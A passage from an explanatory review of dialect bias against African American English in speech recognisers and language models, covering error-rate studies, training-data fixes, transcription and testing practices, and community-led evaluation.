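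Race alone does not explain why the models treated the two Nigerian varieties differently, and prestige alone does not explain why the standard variety lost its advantage when the question was about roommates. That loss could also reflect a preference for Americans, since the experiment included no foreign variety associated with white speakers. Another limitation is that a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, though two native speakers checked them.

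The way people use a model may make the bias worse. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which models showed more bias when they rated AAE and mainstream versions of a tweet together than when they rated them separately. Employers who ask a model to rank applicants are making this kind of comparison.

Some of the bias may come from the training that a model receives after it has learned from web text. Developers often use a reward model, a program that scores possible answers, and train the language model to produce answers with high scores. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models were biased against AAE and steered conversations towards mainstream English. This training could make a chatbot more polite about African Americans while leaving it biased against the way many of them talk.

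### Models that take speech directly

Some newer assistants answer spoken questions without first producing a transcript, so they could react to a person's voice as well as to the words. Holliday's *Perception in Black and White* reviews research showing that people often identify Black speakers even when the grammar is standard. In Holliday's own experiment with 40 listeners, intonation influenced their guesses about a speaker's race. A transcript removes most of this information, so a model that works from sound has more opportunity to behave like the listener in Flores and Rosa's theory.

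Tests of such models have found that their answers differ by the speaker's accent. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), answers to people with Eastern European accents won only 31.6 per cent of comparisons with answers to people with other accents. The answers differed in helpfulness but were almost equally polite, with 88 per cent of comparisons for respectfulness ending in a tie. A user would find this hard to notice because users don't see the better answers other people receive.

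*VIBE* (2026) also found that accents affected advice more than they affected reviews of job candidates. Developers may have worked harder to prevent bias in hiring, as Törnberg suspects they did with names.

These results concern foreign and regional accents, not AAE. Hofmann and colleagues point out that their method would work with speech, and the most informative version would use standard sentences. If a model rated Black speakers lower than white speakers who read the same sentences equally clearly, that would be much better evidence for the literal reading than anything known about recognition errors.

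### Whom users blame

Speakers may also blame themselves for an error. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 African Americans to keep a two-week diary of their experiences with voice technology. Most blamed the technology when it failed. Nine said that its makers had not designed it for accents and slang, and six said that it did not understand their way of speaking. Five blamed themselves, for instance for talking too fast.

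Errors made 77 per cent of the participants frustrated, 52 per cent angry and 36 per cent anxious. Six said that their race came to mind when an error occurred. These figures do not show how common such reactions are among Black users, because the researchers chose people who already believed that the way they spoke caused errors. Even in this group, most people thought the technology was at fault.

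Of the fourteen participants who described whom the technology works better for, five said white people and another five said people without an accent. The second answer repeats the assumption Flores and Rosa object to, that only some people have an accent, so even a person who blames the machine can still accept its makers' idea of normal speech.

*This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed 215 people in four parts of the United States. The largest group was in Atlanta, where 44 per cent of the 86 participants, most of them Black, reported that voice technology excluded their culture or race. Across the four sites, many participants understood that developers had not designed the products for them, yet still felt that the failure was theirs. One participant in Atlanta wrote, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." Another, in Tucson, said that their first thought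 was always what they were doing wrong, even though they knew it was not their fault.

In such cases, the machine makes an error and the user blames their own speech. This fits Flores and Rosa's view that anyone can occupy the position of the white listening subject, including someone listening to themselves. However, people of all backgrounds blame themselves when a device does not work. To show that the effect depends on race, researchers have to expose Black and white users to the same errors.

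*Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* (2023) describes an experiment in which 108 Black and white participants used a voice assistant programmed to make either many errors or few. Kaufman, one of the researchers, said in Carnegie Mellon University's *researchers seek to reduce harm to multicultural users of voice assistants* that being misunderstood by a human or a machine can affect a person's self-esteem. An error that a white user blames on a bad microphone may remind a Black user of a teacher who corrected her grammar.

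### Does changing one's speech help?

Flores and Rosa argue that racialised people gain little by changing how they talk. Users of voice technology evidently think otherwise, since 28 of the 30 people in the diary study said they had done so. Just over half of those 28 agreed that they had to do so because the technology does not understand people of their race, but eight strongly disagreed.

*Machine Listening* (AIP Publishing, 2024) describes an experiment by researchers from Google and two universities on how people change their speech when talking to a voice assistant. Nineteen Black adults who had had trouble with voice technology asked the same questions as if to an assistant, to someone they knew and to a stranger. In the 153 recordings, they spoke more slowly to the imagined assistant and varied their pitch less. Michelle Cohn, one of the researchers, thinks people have a "mode" for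 talking to machines.

Slowing down for a device is not unique to AAE speakers. *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* reports that adults and children in general spoke more slowly and at a higher pitch to a device than to a person. Black users may slow down more often or for better reasons, but showing that would require a comparison group.

The researchers did not report whether the slower, flatter speech produced fewer errors, and it may not have. Halcyon Lawrence found that over-enunciating rarely helped with machines, and speaking slowly does not add an "is" to "he a pastor". Changing the grammar should help more, judging by Mojarad and Tang's results for the null copula and the low error rate in Rochester.

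Users also report that changing how they speak affects the results. A young woman in the diary study noticed "a different result" when she avoided her dialect. A participant on the Gulf Coast told Liang and Wassink that slow, deliberate speech worked but felt like "talking to a foreigner". However, people tend to remember the attempt that succeeded, and a second attempt might have worked without any change in speech.

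Using standard grammar probably does not remove the whole gap in error rates. Ezema and colleagues extracted 3,042 pairs of short phrases that Black and white tutors had both said, and Whisper's word error rate was 0.58 for the Black tutors and 0.52 for the white ones. These tutors were college graduates at work, so many may already have been adapting their speech, though the researchers did not measure how much AAE the tutors used. Pronunciation is harder to change than grammar, especially while teaching.

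Switching to mainstream English probably does reduce recognition errors, and it affects text-based language models even more clearly. Törnberg's models were 31 points more likely to rate a person as hireable when the same text was in mainstream English. Switching seems to affect human listeners less, since it spared the professor in *Dialect on Trial* only some unfavourable judgements. If these findings hold up, Flores and Rosa's pessimism about changing one's speech applies better to human listeners than to the machines tested so far. Assistants that work directly from sound could respond more like people, because the speaker's voice remains when the grammar changes.

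### What adapting costs

Adapting their speech burdens speakers even when it works. In the diary study, having to change how they talked bothered 67 per cent of participants and frustrated 53 per cent. A Gulf Coast participant in Liang and Wassink's survey described putting on "my white voice" for Siri when they wanted a quick result. Another, in Tucson, said they had to think about how they were talking much more than in daily life. Having to do so is a particular nuisance because the technology's main attraction is that people can use it while driving or cooking.

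Speakers also can't fix some errors by changing their grammar, such as by saying "is" where they would normally leave it out. One person on the Gulf Coast reported that Siri did not recognise most of the names "with black cultural roots" in their contacts and called the wrong people. Nearly half of the Atlanta group said they stopped using the technology when it failed, although some may have meant only on that occasion.

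Word error rate does not measure this effort. Suppose a woman asks for a song twice in her usual way, the request fails both times, and she succeeds on the third attempt in careful mainstream English. Someone who counts completed requests would record a success, and a tester who scored only the last attempt would find a WER of zero. The company would also have a clear, correctly transcribed recording of her mainstream English, a kind of speech it already has plenty of. If many customers do the same, recordings from devices will contain much less AAE than those customers speak at home.

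## What more training data has achieved

If AAE speakers switch to mainstream English when they talk to their devices, recordings collected from those devices will contain little AAE unless the collectors look for it. Several teams have looked for AAE recordings or changed the mix of dialects in a system's training data. Their results are the best test of whether a shortage of AAE recordings explains the recognition gap.

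Developers can add speech of any kind to the training data and expect some of it to be AAE. They can also add AAE specifically, or select AAE recordings with features the system gets wrong, such as the null copula. Researchers have tried the first two approaches, but apparently not the third.

### The case for a shortage

AAE is scarce in some training sets. Garg, Huo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English with Audio Classification*, examined the transcribed voice queries that Google used for training. Only 5 per cent came from southern states, and a program labelled 2 per cent of those as AAE. Southern AAE therefore made up about 0.1 per cent of the set.

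The clearest evidence that a shortage of training data causes errors comes from Irish, which has three main dialects and no spoken standard. In *Towards dialect-inclusive recognition in a low-resource language*, Lonergan, Qian and colleagues (2023) trained a recogniser on about 46 hours of each dialect, then trained it again without the Ulster recordings. The word error rate rose from 26.3 to 46.1 per cent for Ulster speakers, but only from 20.0 to 22.8 per cent for Munster speakers. The researchers and the system design were the same both times, so the missing recordings must have caused the increase.

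The nearest equivalent for AAE is Dorn's 2019 work on dialect-specific models. *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (Chang, Chou and colleagues, 2024) reports Dorn's finding that models trained only on AAE did 18.6 per cent better than models trained on both AAE and mainstream speech. Chang and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from too little AAE in the training data and not from any inherent difficulty in its sounds. Dorn's result supports the claim about training data better than the claim about sounds, since a system can improve on AAE and still make more errors on it than on mainstream speech. If both kinds of model had the same AAE recordings, the result also suggests that AAE's share of the data matters as well as the number of hours, because adding mainstream speech made the models worse.

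Gains can be very large for a variety that a system has hardly encountered. *TRIDENT* (2025) summarises work by Madden and colleagues on Jamaican Patois, for which they collected about 43 hours of speech. A large version of Whisper had a WER of 89 per cent on Patois, and a smaller version fine-tuned on it had 30 per cent. They also fitted a formula to their results, with M for the size of the model and D for the amount of training data:

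WER = 158.06 × M^(−0.255) × D^(−0.269)

Doubling the data multiplies the WER by 2^(−0.269), or 0.83, a reduction of 17 per cent. Doubling the size of the model reduces it by 16 per cent, so data helps only slightly more. Developers would need about 13 times as much data to halve the WER through data alone. Patois is further from mainstream English than AAE is, so the numbers may not carry over to AAE, but the formula shows why early recordings help much more than later ones.

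### More speech of any kind

The most encouraging result for simply adding speech comes from Meta. Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*, paid 593 people in the United States to record voice commands, such as a request for a song, and released the recordings as a test set called Fair-Speech. They used it to compare two of Meta's recognisers, both trained on videos:

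| Training data | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 29,800 hours | 14.2% | 6.3% |
| Over 2 million hours | 4.9% | 4.0% |

The gap fell from 7.9 percentage points to 0.9, although nobody had selected AAE for the larger training set. The extra data may not explain the whole drop, because the second recogniser was also nearly six times as large. It is also unclear how far the gap closed. In the table's averages, white speakers' error rate is about 0.8 times that of Black speakers. But when Veliche and colleagues analysed the same recogniser with a regression that allowed for differences between individual speakers, the ratio was 0.51.

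Chang and colleagues got a less hopeful result from models that first learn from untranscribed audio. They trained recognisers on 100 hours of audiobooks, either from scratch or on top of one of four pre-trained models. They then tested the recognisers on 922 clips from CORAAL and 922 clips of interviews with young white speakers, matched as closely as possible for age, gender and length.

| Pre-trained model | WER, CORAAL | WER, white speakers | Gap in points |
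|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8% | 65.3% | 9.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 52.8% | 37.2% | 15.6 |
| XLS-R | 52.7% | 39.0% | 13.7 |
| HuBERT | 43.7% | 29.8% | 13.9 |
| WavLM | 28.1% | 21.3% | 6.8 |

Pre-training reduced errors for both groups but widened the gap between them in three of the four models. WavLM, the exception, was trained partly on podcasts and YouTube videos, which probably contain more AAE than the audiobooks used to train wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. The models differ in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence that the training data made the difference.

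Differences in recording quality could explain some of the gap in all five rows. The white speakers sat in a sound-insulated booth, and software that rates audio on a five-point scale gave their clips 3.0 and the CORAAL clips 2.3. The booth cannot explain why error rates also rose with dialect density within CORAAL, although Princeville's cassette tapes may have contributed to that rise.

Training on more general speech therefore seems to lower error rates for everyone, but its effect on the gap may depend on how much AAE the data includes. Chang and colleagues cite Google's Universal Speech Model, which was pre-trained on 12 million hours of multilingual YouTube audio and achieved a WER of 11.2 per cent on CORAAL. This is much lower than the figures in the table, but without a figure for white speakers it doesn't show whether the gap narrowed. Scaling up has not reliably helped in other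 tests. Metzger and colleagues found no steady narrowing of the gap for other accents, and Mojarad and Tang found that larger models were not consistently less affected by individual AAE features.

### How Google found AAE in its own recordings

Garg and colleagues wanted to improve a recogniser for short voice queries, but the AAE recordings they had were long interviews and YouTube videos. They first trained a classifier to distinguish AAE from other English. They used about 20 hours of CORAAL and 23 hours of YouTube as examples of AAE, and mainstream speech from YouTube and American recordings from Common Voice as counterexamples. They cut the long recordings into pieces of 5 to 20 seconds to make them more like queries.

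Next, they ran the classifier on untranscribed queries from the parts of the South where AAE is common and from the country's 70 largest metropolitan areas. It scored each query from 0 to 1, and they kept those with at least 0.7. This left about 8.4 million queries, or 1.8 per cent of the untranscribed collection. A larger recogniser transcribed them, and the team fine-tuned the smaller recogniser on the transcribed queries.

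| Test recordings | Mainstream, before | Mainstream, after | AAE, before | AAE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South (AAE) and mostly mainstream regions | 5.2% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| 70 largest metropolitan areas | 4.3% | 4.4% | 6.6% | 6.4% |
| Short phrases found in both varieties | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.1% | 1.8% |

Google's headline figures come from the first row. The AAE error rate fell by 0.5 points, which is 7.7 per cent of 6.5. Garg and colleagues define the disparity as the extra errors on AAE relative to the mainstream rate:

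before: (6.5 − 5.2) / 5.2 = 25.0%

after: (6.0 − 5.2) / 5.2 = 15.4%

The disparity shrank by more than a third. Garg and colleagues give the reduction as 38.5 per cent in one place and 38.9 per cent in another because of rounding. An AAE speaker would see one fewer wrong word in every 200.

The same relative improvement could leave a much less accurate recogniser hard to use. Suppose a system for transcribing conversation started with error rates of 28 per cent on mainstream speech and 35 per cent on AAE, also a disparity of 25 per cent. Cutting the AAE rate by 7.7 per cent would bring it to 32.3 per cent and the disparity to 15.4 per cent, but the system would still get almost one in three words of AAE wrong.

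The results on short phrases show that the recogniser learned something about AAE pronunciation, because the words were the same in both varieties. In one query, it had transcribed "car" as "cough", but after fine-tuning it transcribed the query correctly. However, the gap in this row shrank partly because errors on mainstream speech rose slightly.

The study's main weakness is that the classifier chose both the training and the test recordings, so any AAE it failed to recognise was missing from both. In a check on 100 queries with human labels, it found 94.7 per cent of the AAE, but on a fuller set it found only 30.6 per cent. The improvement may therefore apply mostly to AAE that is easy to identify. Garg and colleagues recommend testing on recordings that the classifier did not select.

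They also conclude that careful selection matters more than quantity. On the southern test, 2.8 million southern queries lowered the AAE error rate to 6.1 per cent, while twice as many queries from the large metropolitan areas lowered it only to 6.3. The southern queries alone produced the smallest disparity, 10.9 per cent, but this was partly because the mainstream error rate had risen to 5.5. Training on all the data gave the lowest AAE error rate, by a slight margin.

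### Telling the system who is speaking

In *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, Amazon researchers Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022) compared two ways to improve a voice assistant's speech recognition for one group of users. They either gave the recogniser more recordings from the group or added a label to the sound input that showed whether the speaker belonged to it. The group came from ZIP codes in which at least 75 per cent of residents belonged to one census category and for which the recogniser was least confident. The researchers did not name the category, so the results may not concern Black Americans.

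| Change | Group's share of training data | Extra errors relative to other users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 56.3% |
| More recordings | 9.0% | 46.2% |
| Group label | 0.8% | 38.5% |
| Both | 9.0% | 40.0% |

Adding the label helped more than increasing the group's share of the data elevenfold, and doing both was no better than adding the label alone. This would not be expected if only the hours of audio mattered. The recogniser could evidently learn a lot from the few recordings it already had, as long as it had a cue for when to apply what it learned. This resembles Staum Casasanto's experiment, in which listeners who saw a Black face understood shortened words faster.

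The extra recordings may have helped less because their transcripts were poor. Another recogniser produced the transcripts, so any mistakes it made with this group's speech would have become part of the training data. Human transcribers also struggled with this group's speech. When three people transcribed each recording independently, all three disagreed on 26 per cent of the recordings from this group and 17 per cent of the others.

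### Why the gains may stall

Training on new recordings can teach a system about a particular collection rather than the dialect. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on CORAAL, it transcribed other CORAAL recordings better but a documentary much worse. *What Is in a WER?* (Hamed, 2026) reports a milder case in Sudanese Arabic, where fine-tuning helped with new speakers from the same collection but brought no significant gain on a second one. Much of the error on the second collection came from spelling. When Hamed standardised a few spelling conventions, the WER of the fine-tuned models fell by 10.8 to 12.7 points, compared with 4.9 to 7.1 points for models without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models had apparently learned the first collection's spelling habits, which counted as errors on the second. CORAAL's transcribers also had their own conventions, so some of what a system learns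 from their transcripts may not apply to other collections.

Training can also leave errors on rare constructions uncorrected, because it optimises a system for low average error. If a construction occurs once in 500 words and causes one error each time, fixing it completely would lower the WER by only 0.2 points. Google's voice queries are a particularly poor source of such constructions. Somebody searching for a restaurant has little reason to say "he a pastor" or "Sue be singing", so millions of queries may help a recogniser with AAE vowels but hardly at all with AAE grammar.

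Mojarad and Tang therefore recommend selecting training recordings for the features, and combinations of features, that cause the most errors. They write that existing fine-tuning for fairness has mostly treated an accent group as a single category. *Automatic Dialect Density Estimation for African American English* (2022) describes software that estimates the dialect density of speech, which could help find suitable recordings. But a recording full of dropped consonants could score highly without containing any null copulas. A fair test would train two copies of a recogniser on the same number of hours of AAE, one on recordings chosen at random and the other on recordings chosen for their grammar, and then compare their errors on each feature.

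Training a recogniser on equal amounts of speech from each dialect may not make it equally accurate for all of them. Lonergan and colleagues trained one on the same number of hours from each of three Irish dialects, and its error rates were 26.3 per cent for Ulster, 23.7 for Connacht and 20.0 for Munster. In a smaller version of the experiment, they used 46 hours of Ulster speech and only 16 hours of each of the others. The error rate was still highest for Ulster, at 31.0 per cent, compared with 25.8 for Munster.

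Lonergan and colleagues think similarity between the dialects explains the result. Connacht and Munster speech have more in common, so recordings of one help with the other, while Ulster speech is more distant from both. The test included only about 50 minutes of each dialect, so its Ulster speakers may also just have been harder to understand. If similarity is the reason, AAE may need more than its proportional share of recordings to reach the same accuracy as mainstream varieties that resemble one another. The Irish case also shows that unequal results can arise without a dominant standard in the training data.

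### Where the gap stands in 2026

The most recent comparison of Black and white speakers is *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* by Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026). They ran nine open systems on Fair-Speech. In all nine, Black speakers had the highest error rate of seven ethnic groups. The table gives the word error rate (WER) for five of them.

| System | Black speakers | White speakers | Hispanic speakers |
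|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 18.6% | 10.5% | 7.6% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | 5.6% |
| Granite-Speech 8B | 12.1% | 7.6% | 5.5% |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 11.7% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 2.9% |

Qwen3-ASR 1.7B was the most accurate system for Black speakers, yet it still made three times as many errors for them as for white speakers. Its gap of 5.7 percentage points is much smaller than the 16-point gap that Koenecke and colleagues found in 2020. However, it was tested on short commands, which are easier to recognise than the interviews used in 2020, so the smaller gap is weak evidence of progress.

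For the large version of Whisper, the gap between Black and white speakers is probably wider than in the newer test's results, which show it almost closed. Veliche and colleagues had tested Whisper small on the same dataset and found a similar error rate for Black speakers, 17.0 per cent, but only 4.5 per cent for white speakers. For an earlier large version, they found rates of 9.5 and 4.0 per cent. Something in the newer test may have inflated the error rate for white speakers.

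Other features of Fair-Speech make the gap hard to interpret. Ginjala and colleagues write that everyone read the same sentences, but Veliche and colleagues, who made the dataset, say that participants made up their own commands in response to broad prompts, so differences in wording could account for some of the gap. Participants stated their race, but nobody counted the AAE features in their speech. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, also point out that the men in Fair-Speech are far more likely than the women to be Black. Speech recognition made more errors on men's speech than on women's, so a comparison by race alone mixes the effects of race and gender.

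Herron and colleagues also calculate how many speakers such comparisons need. If δ is the gap a researcher wants to detect and σ is the typical spread between speakers, each group needs

n > 2(z_α + z_β)² σ² / δ²

speakers, where the two z values depend on how much risk of a wrong conclusion the researcher accepts. With usual choices, a gap of 10 points and a spread of 15 points require about 35 people in each group. A gap of 5 points requires about 140 if the spread stays the same, and more recordings from the same people cannot make up for having too few. Fair-Speech, with 180 Black and 124 white speakers, is roughly large enough. The test by Scott and colleagues, with four speakers per group, falls far short.

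The current gap for conversational AAE is unknown, because no published test appears to compare current commercial systems on AAE conversation and similar conversation in mainstream English. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public ranking that covered 86 open and commercial systems by March 2026 and uses CORAAL as one of its tests of long recordings. But the published averages combine CORAAL with business calls and TED talks, and the ranking has no matching interviews with white speakers. Recent fine-tuning results are also scarce. The closest is the 2025 study of tutors, in which fine-tuning narrowed the gap between Black and white speakers but did not close it.

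### What a shortage of data explains

A shortage of training recordings in a speaker's dialect is enough to explain three results, without assuming that recognisers react to race. Google's recogniser improved when it was trained on more AAE recordings, white speakers in Newcastle have trouble with recognisers, and Black speakers in Rochester who used few AAE features had error rates close to those of white Californians.

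The amount of training data alone does not explain the unequal results for Irish or the effect of Amazon's label. Both fit a broader version of the data account, in which errors also depend on how similar the dialects are and whether the system can identify the dialect. The Fair-Speech results are harder to explain this way. Black speakers had more errors than Hispanic and Native American speakers, and in Veliche and colleagues' tests of Whisper, people whose first language was not English had fewer errors than native speakers. A shortage of data could produce this pattern if AAE was rarer in the training data than the other groups' speech, but nobody has measured whether it was.

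Google already had millions of suitable queries when Garg and colleagues began, and they found them with a classifier trained on about 43 hours of AAE. The company could have reduced the gap earlier without recording anyone new, and the shortage of AAE recordings in its training set does not explain why it had not.

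## Fixes that change the listener instead of the speaker

Google's delay suggests that the remedy depends partly on how developers use speech, not only on how much of it they collect. Flores and Rosa likewise argue that the listening has to change. For a speech recogniser, that could mean changing the transcripts it learns from, the tests it has to pass or the uses its owners allow. Researchers have mostly worked on the technology. Of the 44 papers that Cunningham and colleagues reviewed in 2025, 31 came from machine learning and language processing and only 2 from linguistics. The team also found a shortage of work on who should govern these systems.

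### Changing how the speaker sounds

Accent-conversion software, such as the call-centre app that Rosa and Flores criticised, changes the speaker's pronunciation instead. A company could also use such software to convert an AAE pronunciation of "car" to a mainstream one before speech recognition. If this worked well, it would lower the error rate just as training the recogniser on AAE would. But it would not help with "he a pastor", because converting the accent would not add "is".

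Whether it is objectionable to convert a speaker's voice into mainstream-sounding audio depends partly on who hears the result. Every recogniser already turns many pronunciations of "car" into one spelling, and few people would mind if one step in that process produced converted audio that nobody played. It is different if a customer hears the altered voice, or if an employer requires it. Error rates don't measure this difference, but Flores and Rosa's concept helps identify it by drawing attention to whether the fix treats the speaker's voice as the fault. A general respect for consent would also rule out the worst cases.

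### Transcripts that keep AAE grammar

Developers could hire transcribers who know AAE and tell them to write its grammar as spoken. Transcribers without that knowledge can make errors like those of the Philadelphia court reporters, but recruiting people who have it may be difficult. Heuser and colleagues tried to reach such transcribers by putting the African American accent label on one of their two Rev orders. The results did not clearly show that using the label preserved more AAE grammar, and some of the same people may have worked on both orders.

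Speakers of a variety can also help write the rules for transcribing it. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues, 2025) describes a project by Google and the University of Western Australia on this variety, which about 80 per cent of Indigenous Australians speak. Because it has no agreed national spelling, an Indigenous team collected more than 100 hours of YouTube videos, accepting only speakers who used at least two features that distinguish the variety from standard Australian English. The project based its first transcription rules on these videos. Under one rule, transcribers keep tags such as "unna" and "inni". The team expects to add more rules with the community's help.

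Faithful transcripts do not suit every purpose. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that a computer can act on a voice command only after it is converted into a standard instruction, but that standardising a message to a friend removes some of the speaker's expression of identity. Heuser and colleagues suggest letting customers choose whether a transcript keeps a variety's grammar or replaces it with standard constructions. Rev already offers a similar choice for hesitations and repetitions. *Reverb* (2024) describes a setting that runs from 0 (tidied) to 1 (verbatim), and reports that caption readers preferred a middle setting.

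One recogniser can learn to produce both verbatim and tidied transcripts if each training transcript is tagged with its style. Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026), in *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, trained versions of Whisper on a mixture of the two styles, some with tags and some without. When only 10 per cent of the transcripts were verbatim, the untagged version scored 2 per cent on reproducing hesitations and the tagged version about 80 per cent.

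If AAE grammar works the same way as fillers like "um", developers could add a few faithful AAE transcripts to a large stock of tidied ones, as long as they labelled both. AAE grammar may be harder, though, because an "um" is a sound in the recording, while transcribing "he a pastor" correctly requires the system to learn not to add "is".

Anyone who wants accurate records has reason to make these changes, even without Flores and Rosa's theory. The theory does imply that companies should test applicants' knowledge of African American English instead of assuming it from their race, though a careful recruiter would probably do that anyway.

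### Accepting more than one correct transcript

Testers can also accept more than one correct transcript. McNamara and colleagues obtained a verbatim and a lightly edited transcript of 16 hours of podcasts. A program aligned the two and built a network that branches wherever they differ. It then scored each recogniser against the path through the network that gave the fewest errors.

| System | WER, verbatim reference | WER, edited reference | WER, either accepted |
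|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's commercial service | 11.2% | 9.6% | 5.5% |
| Rev, set to verbatim | 8.0% | 12.3% | 5.4% |
| Rev, set to non-verbatim | 12.5% | 7.1% | 5.2% |

OpenAI's service looks three points worse than Rev's verbatim setting when only the verbatim transcript counts as correct, but the two are nearly equal when either transcript is accepted. If the scoring program could switch between transcripts at every word, it would accept nonsense such as "this is i'm imagine you had to guess", so McNamara and colleagues made it choose between whole phrases.

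Scoring a recogniser against more than one reference transcript could hide the error that matters most for AAE. Suppose one transcriber writes "he a pastor" and another tidies the grammar to "he is a pastor". A recogniser that always adds the verb would get a perfect score on that sentence. Testers have to decide which alternatives to accept. "Gonna" and "going to" are usually both acceptable, but an added "is" should count as an error unless the user asked for standard grammar.

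Hutchinson and colleagues plan a narrower version that does not count spellings the community accepts, such as "Blak" for "Black", as errors. They also plan to interview Aboriginal people about how much an exact match with the reference matters to them.

### Tests before release

A company could refuse to release a recogniser until it met a limit on errors for AAE speakers. Limiting only the gap in error rates between AAE and mainstream speakers would not be enough, because the gap also shrinks when a system gets worse at mainstream speech, as happened to some extent when Google trained only on southern queries. The company would also need a maximum error rate for each group.

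Mojarad and Tang argue for testing individual features too, because an average can hide them. The null copula is hard to test because the reference transcript has no word there for a system to get right or wrong. A tester can instead count how often the output adds "is" or "are".

Finding enough examples is feasible. Mojarad and Tang trained a language model to spot missing verbs in CORAAL's transcripts. It made one mistake in 300 test cases, and they checked its later output by hand. Their final sample had 2,536 utterances with a null copula. If a system that wrongly added the verb 1 per cent of the time faced 300 unrelated examples, the chance that it would make no such error is

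0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Finding no errors in 300 examples would be good evidence that the true error rate is below 1 per cent. Three hundred sentences from only ten people would be much weaker evidence, because one person's sentences tend to resemble each other. Limits on errors involving consonant cluster reduction would be harder to enforce, because even trained annotators often disagree about whether a speaker dropped the consonant.

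Ordinary fairness testing leads to most of this. But a checklist of AAE features would leave out Black speakers who use only standard forms. Flores and Rosa's argument gives a reason to include them, because the literal reading predicts unexplained errors for these speakers.

### Who owns the recordings and judges the results

Even with better transcripts and tests, the company still makes the decisions. Heldreth (2023), in *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices*, announced Project Elevate Black Voices, which moves some of those decisions outside the company. In the project, Google and Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, set out to build a large collection of AAE recordings.

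Howard University says the dataset contains more than 600 hours of speech from 32 states, almost four times the length of CORAAL. The team had found little natural AAE in existing speech data, because Black users have learned to change their voices for devices. So the researchers held events in several cities, where local Black panellists discussed technology and Black culture. They then invited people to contribute recordings over three weeks.

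Howard owns the collection and controls its licensing, while Google may use it to improve its products. At first, only researchers and institutions in the network of historically Black colleges and universities can obtain it, and Howard will consider other applicants later. The project is evidence that a different form of ownership is possible, but the university's announcement includes no error rates, so it is not yet clear whether the project narrows the gap.

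Owning the recordings also gives only limited control. Howard can turn away a company it distrusts, but the announced terms give it no say over how Google tests its recognisers or who buys them. Similarly, an Indigenous committee advises the Australian project on how to collect and share the recordings, but Google pays for the work and set its goal. Hutchinson and colleagues warn that a company can build something a community neither needs nor wants. Some speakers might prefer to use standard English with machines, for example, and there is little research on what they want.

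In their 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues propose giving speakers authority over evaluation as well. Their audit has five steps:

1. Define the setting, the varieties people will speak, the expected users and the level of risk.
2. Build a test set that includes everyday requests, specialist vocabulary, idioms, switching between varieties, and cases the system should refuse. Report the number of speakers, the amount of audio and the recording conditions.
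3. Appoint fluent speakers of each variety as evaluators, along with a technical evaluator and, where the stakes are high, a local expert in the field.
4. Label each failure by type, such as a wrong word, a change of meaning, a harmful "correction" or a reason for distrust.
5. Have community evaluators settle disagreements, record their reasons and decide what needs repair.

If a clinic's software transcribes a patient's "my head be hurting" as "my head is hurting", word error rate counts one wrong word in four. An evaluator fluent in African American English would also record a change of meaning, because the patient meant that the headache keeps coming back.

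Cunningham and colleagues have not tried the audit on a real system, and they propose further studies of whether community-written rules and community judges change accuracy and trust. They also acknowledge that companies can use participation for show. AAE speakers may also disagree with each other about whether a transcript should add "is". The audit requires evaluators to explain their decision but has no rule for whose preference should win.

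Flores and Rosa's theory contributes most here. If standards of correctness already reflect a dominant way of hearing, then changing who applies them could change the result even when nobody makes a careless mistake. A simpler argument for the same change is that people should have a say in technology that affects them.

### When an assistant misunderstands

Lawrence complained that voice assistants continue as though they had understood. A better interface would show the user what the system recognised, make clear that any mistake was the software's, and offer a quick way to correct it. Cunningham and colleagues add that companies should log such failures and treat each as something they are obliged to fix.

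Most of the evidence for this remedy only documents the problem. In Liang and Wassink's survey, 83 per cent of participants said they repeated themselves after a failure, and 27 per cent said they imitated the assistant's way of talking. An error message attributing the failure to the software might keep some of them from feeling that their English was at fault. To find out, researchers could expose Black and white users to the same errors, vary only the message, and measure how users felt and whether they changed how they spoke.

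A polite message would not remove the extra work of correcting errors. If one group's requests fail 10 per cent of the time and another's 5 per cent, the first group has to make twice as many corrections. A system can also prompt the speaker for help only when it detects uncertainty. If someone says "he a pastor" and the system gives "he is a pastor" a probability of 0.95, it will probably add the verb without a prompt.

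Designers already know not to blame users. The concept of the white listening subject adds a reason to expect the same failure to hurt some users more, because the failure repeats a judgement they have heard from people.

### Limits on courts, hiring and health care

Some errors are too harmful to leave for later correction. Cunningham and colleagues want a release checklist that states when a system should not be used. A court could require automatic transcription to meet the accuracy standard for certified reporters when tested on AAE, and keep the audio so that either side could check the transcript. A clinic could have the nurse confirm anything in the transcript that affects treatment.

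In hiring, a better speech recogniser does not stop language models from judging candidates by their dialect. An employer who wanted to avoid this would have to restrict the language models themselves.

There is good evidence that automatic transcripts carry risks, but much less that limiting their use would leave AAE speakers better off. The alternative is often a human transcriber, and the Philadelphia court reporters did not meet their own accuracy standard on AAE. A court that only banned automatic transcripts might therefore not help AAE speakers. Holding people and software to the same standard would make more sense, and discrimination law and ordinary caution support doing so without any theory of listening.

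### When better recognition does harm

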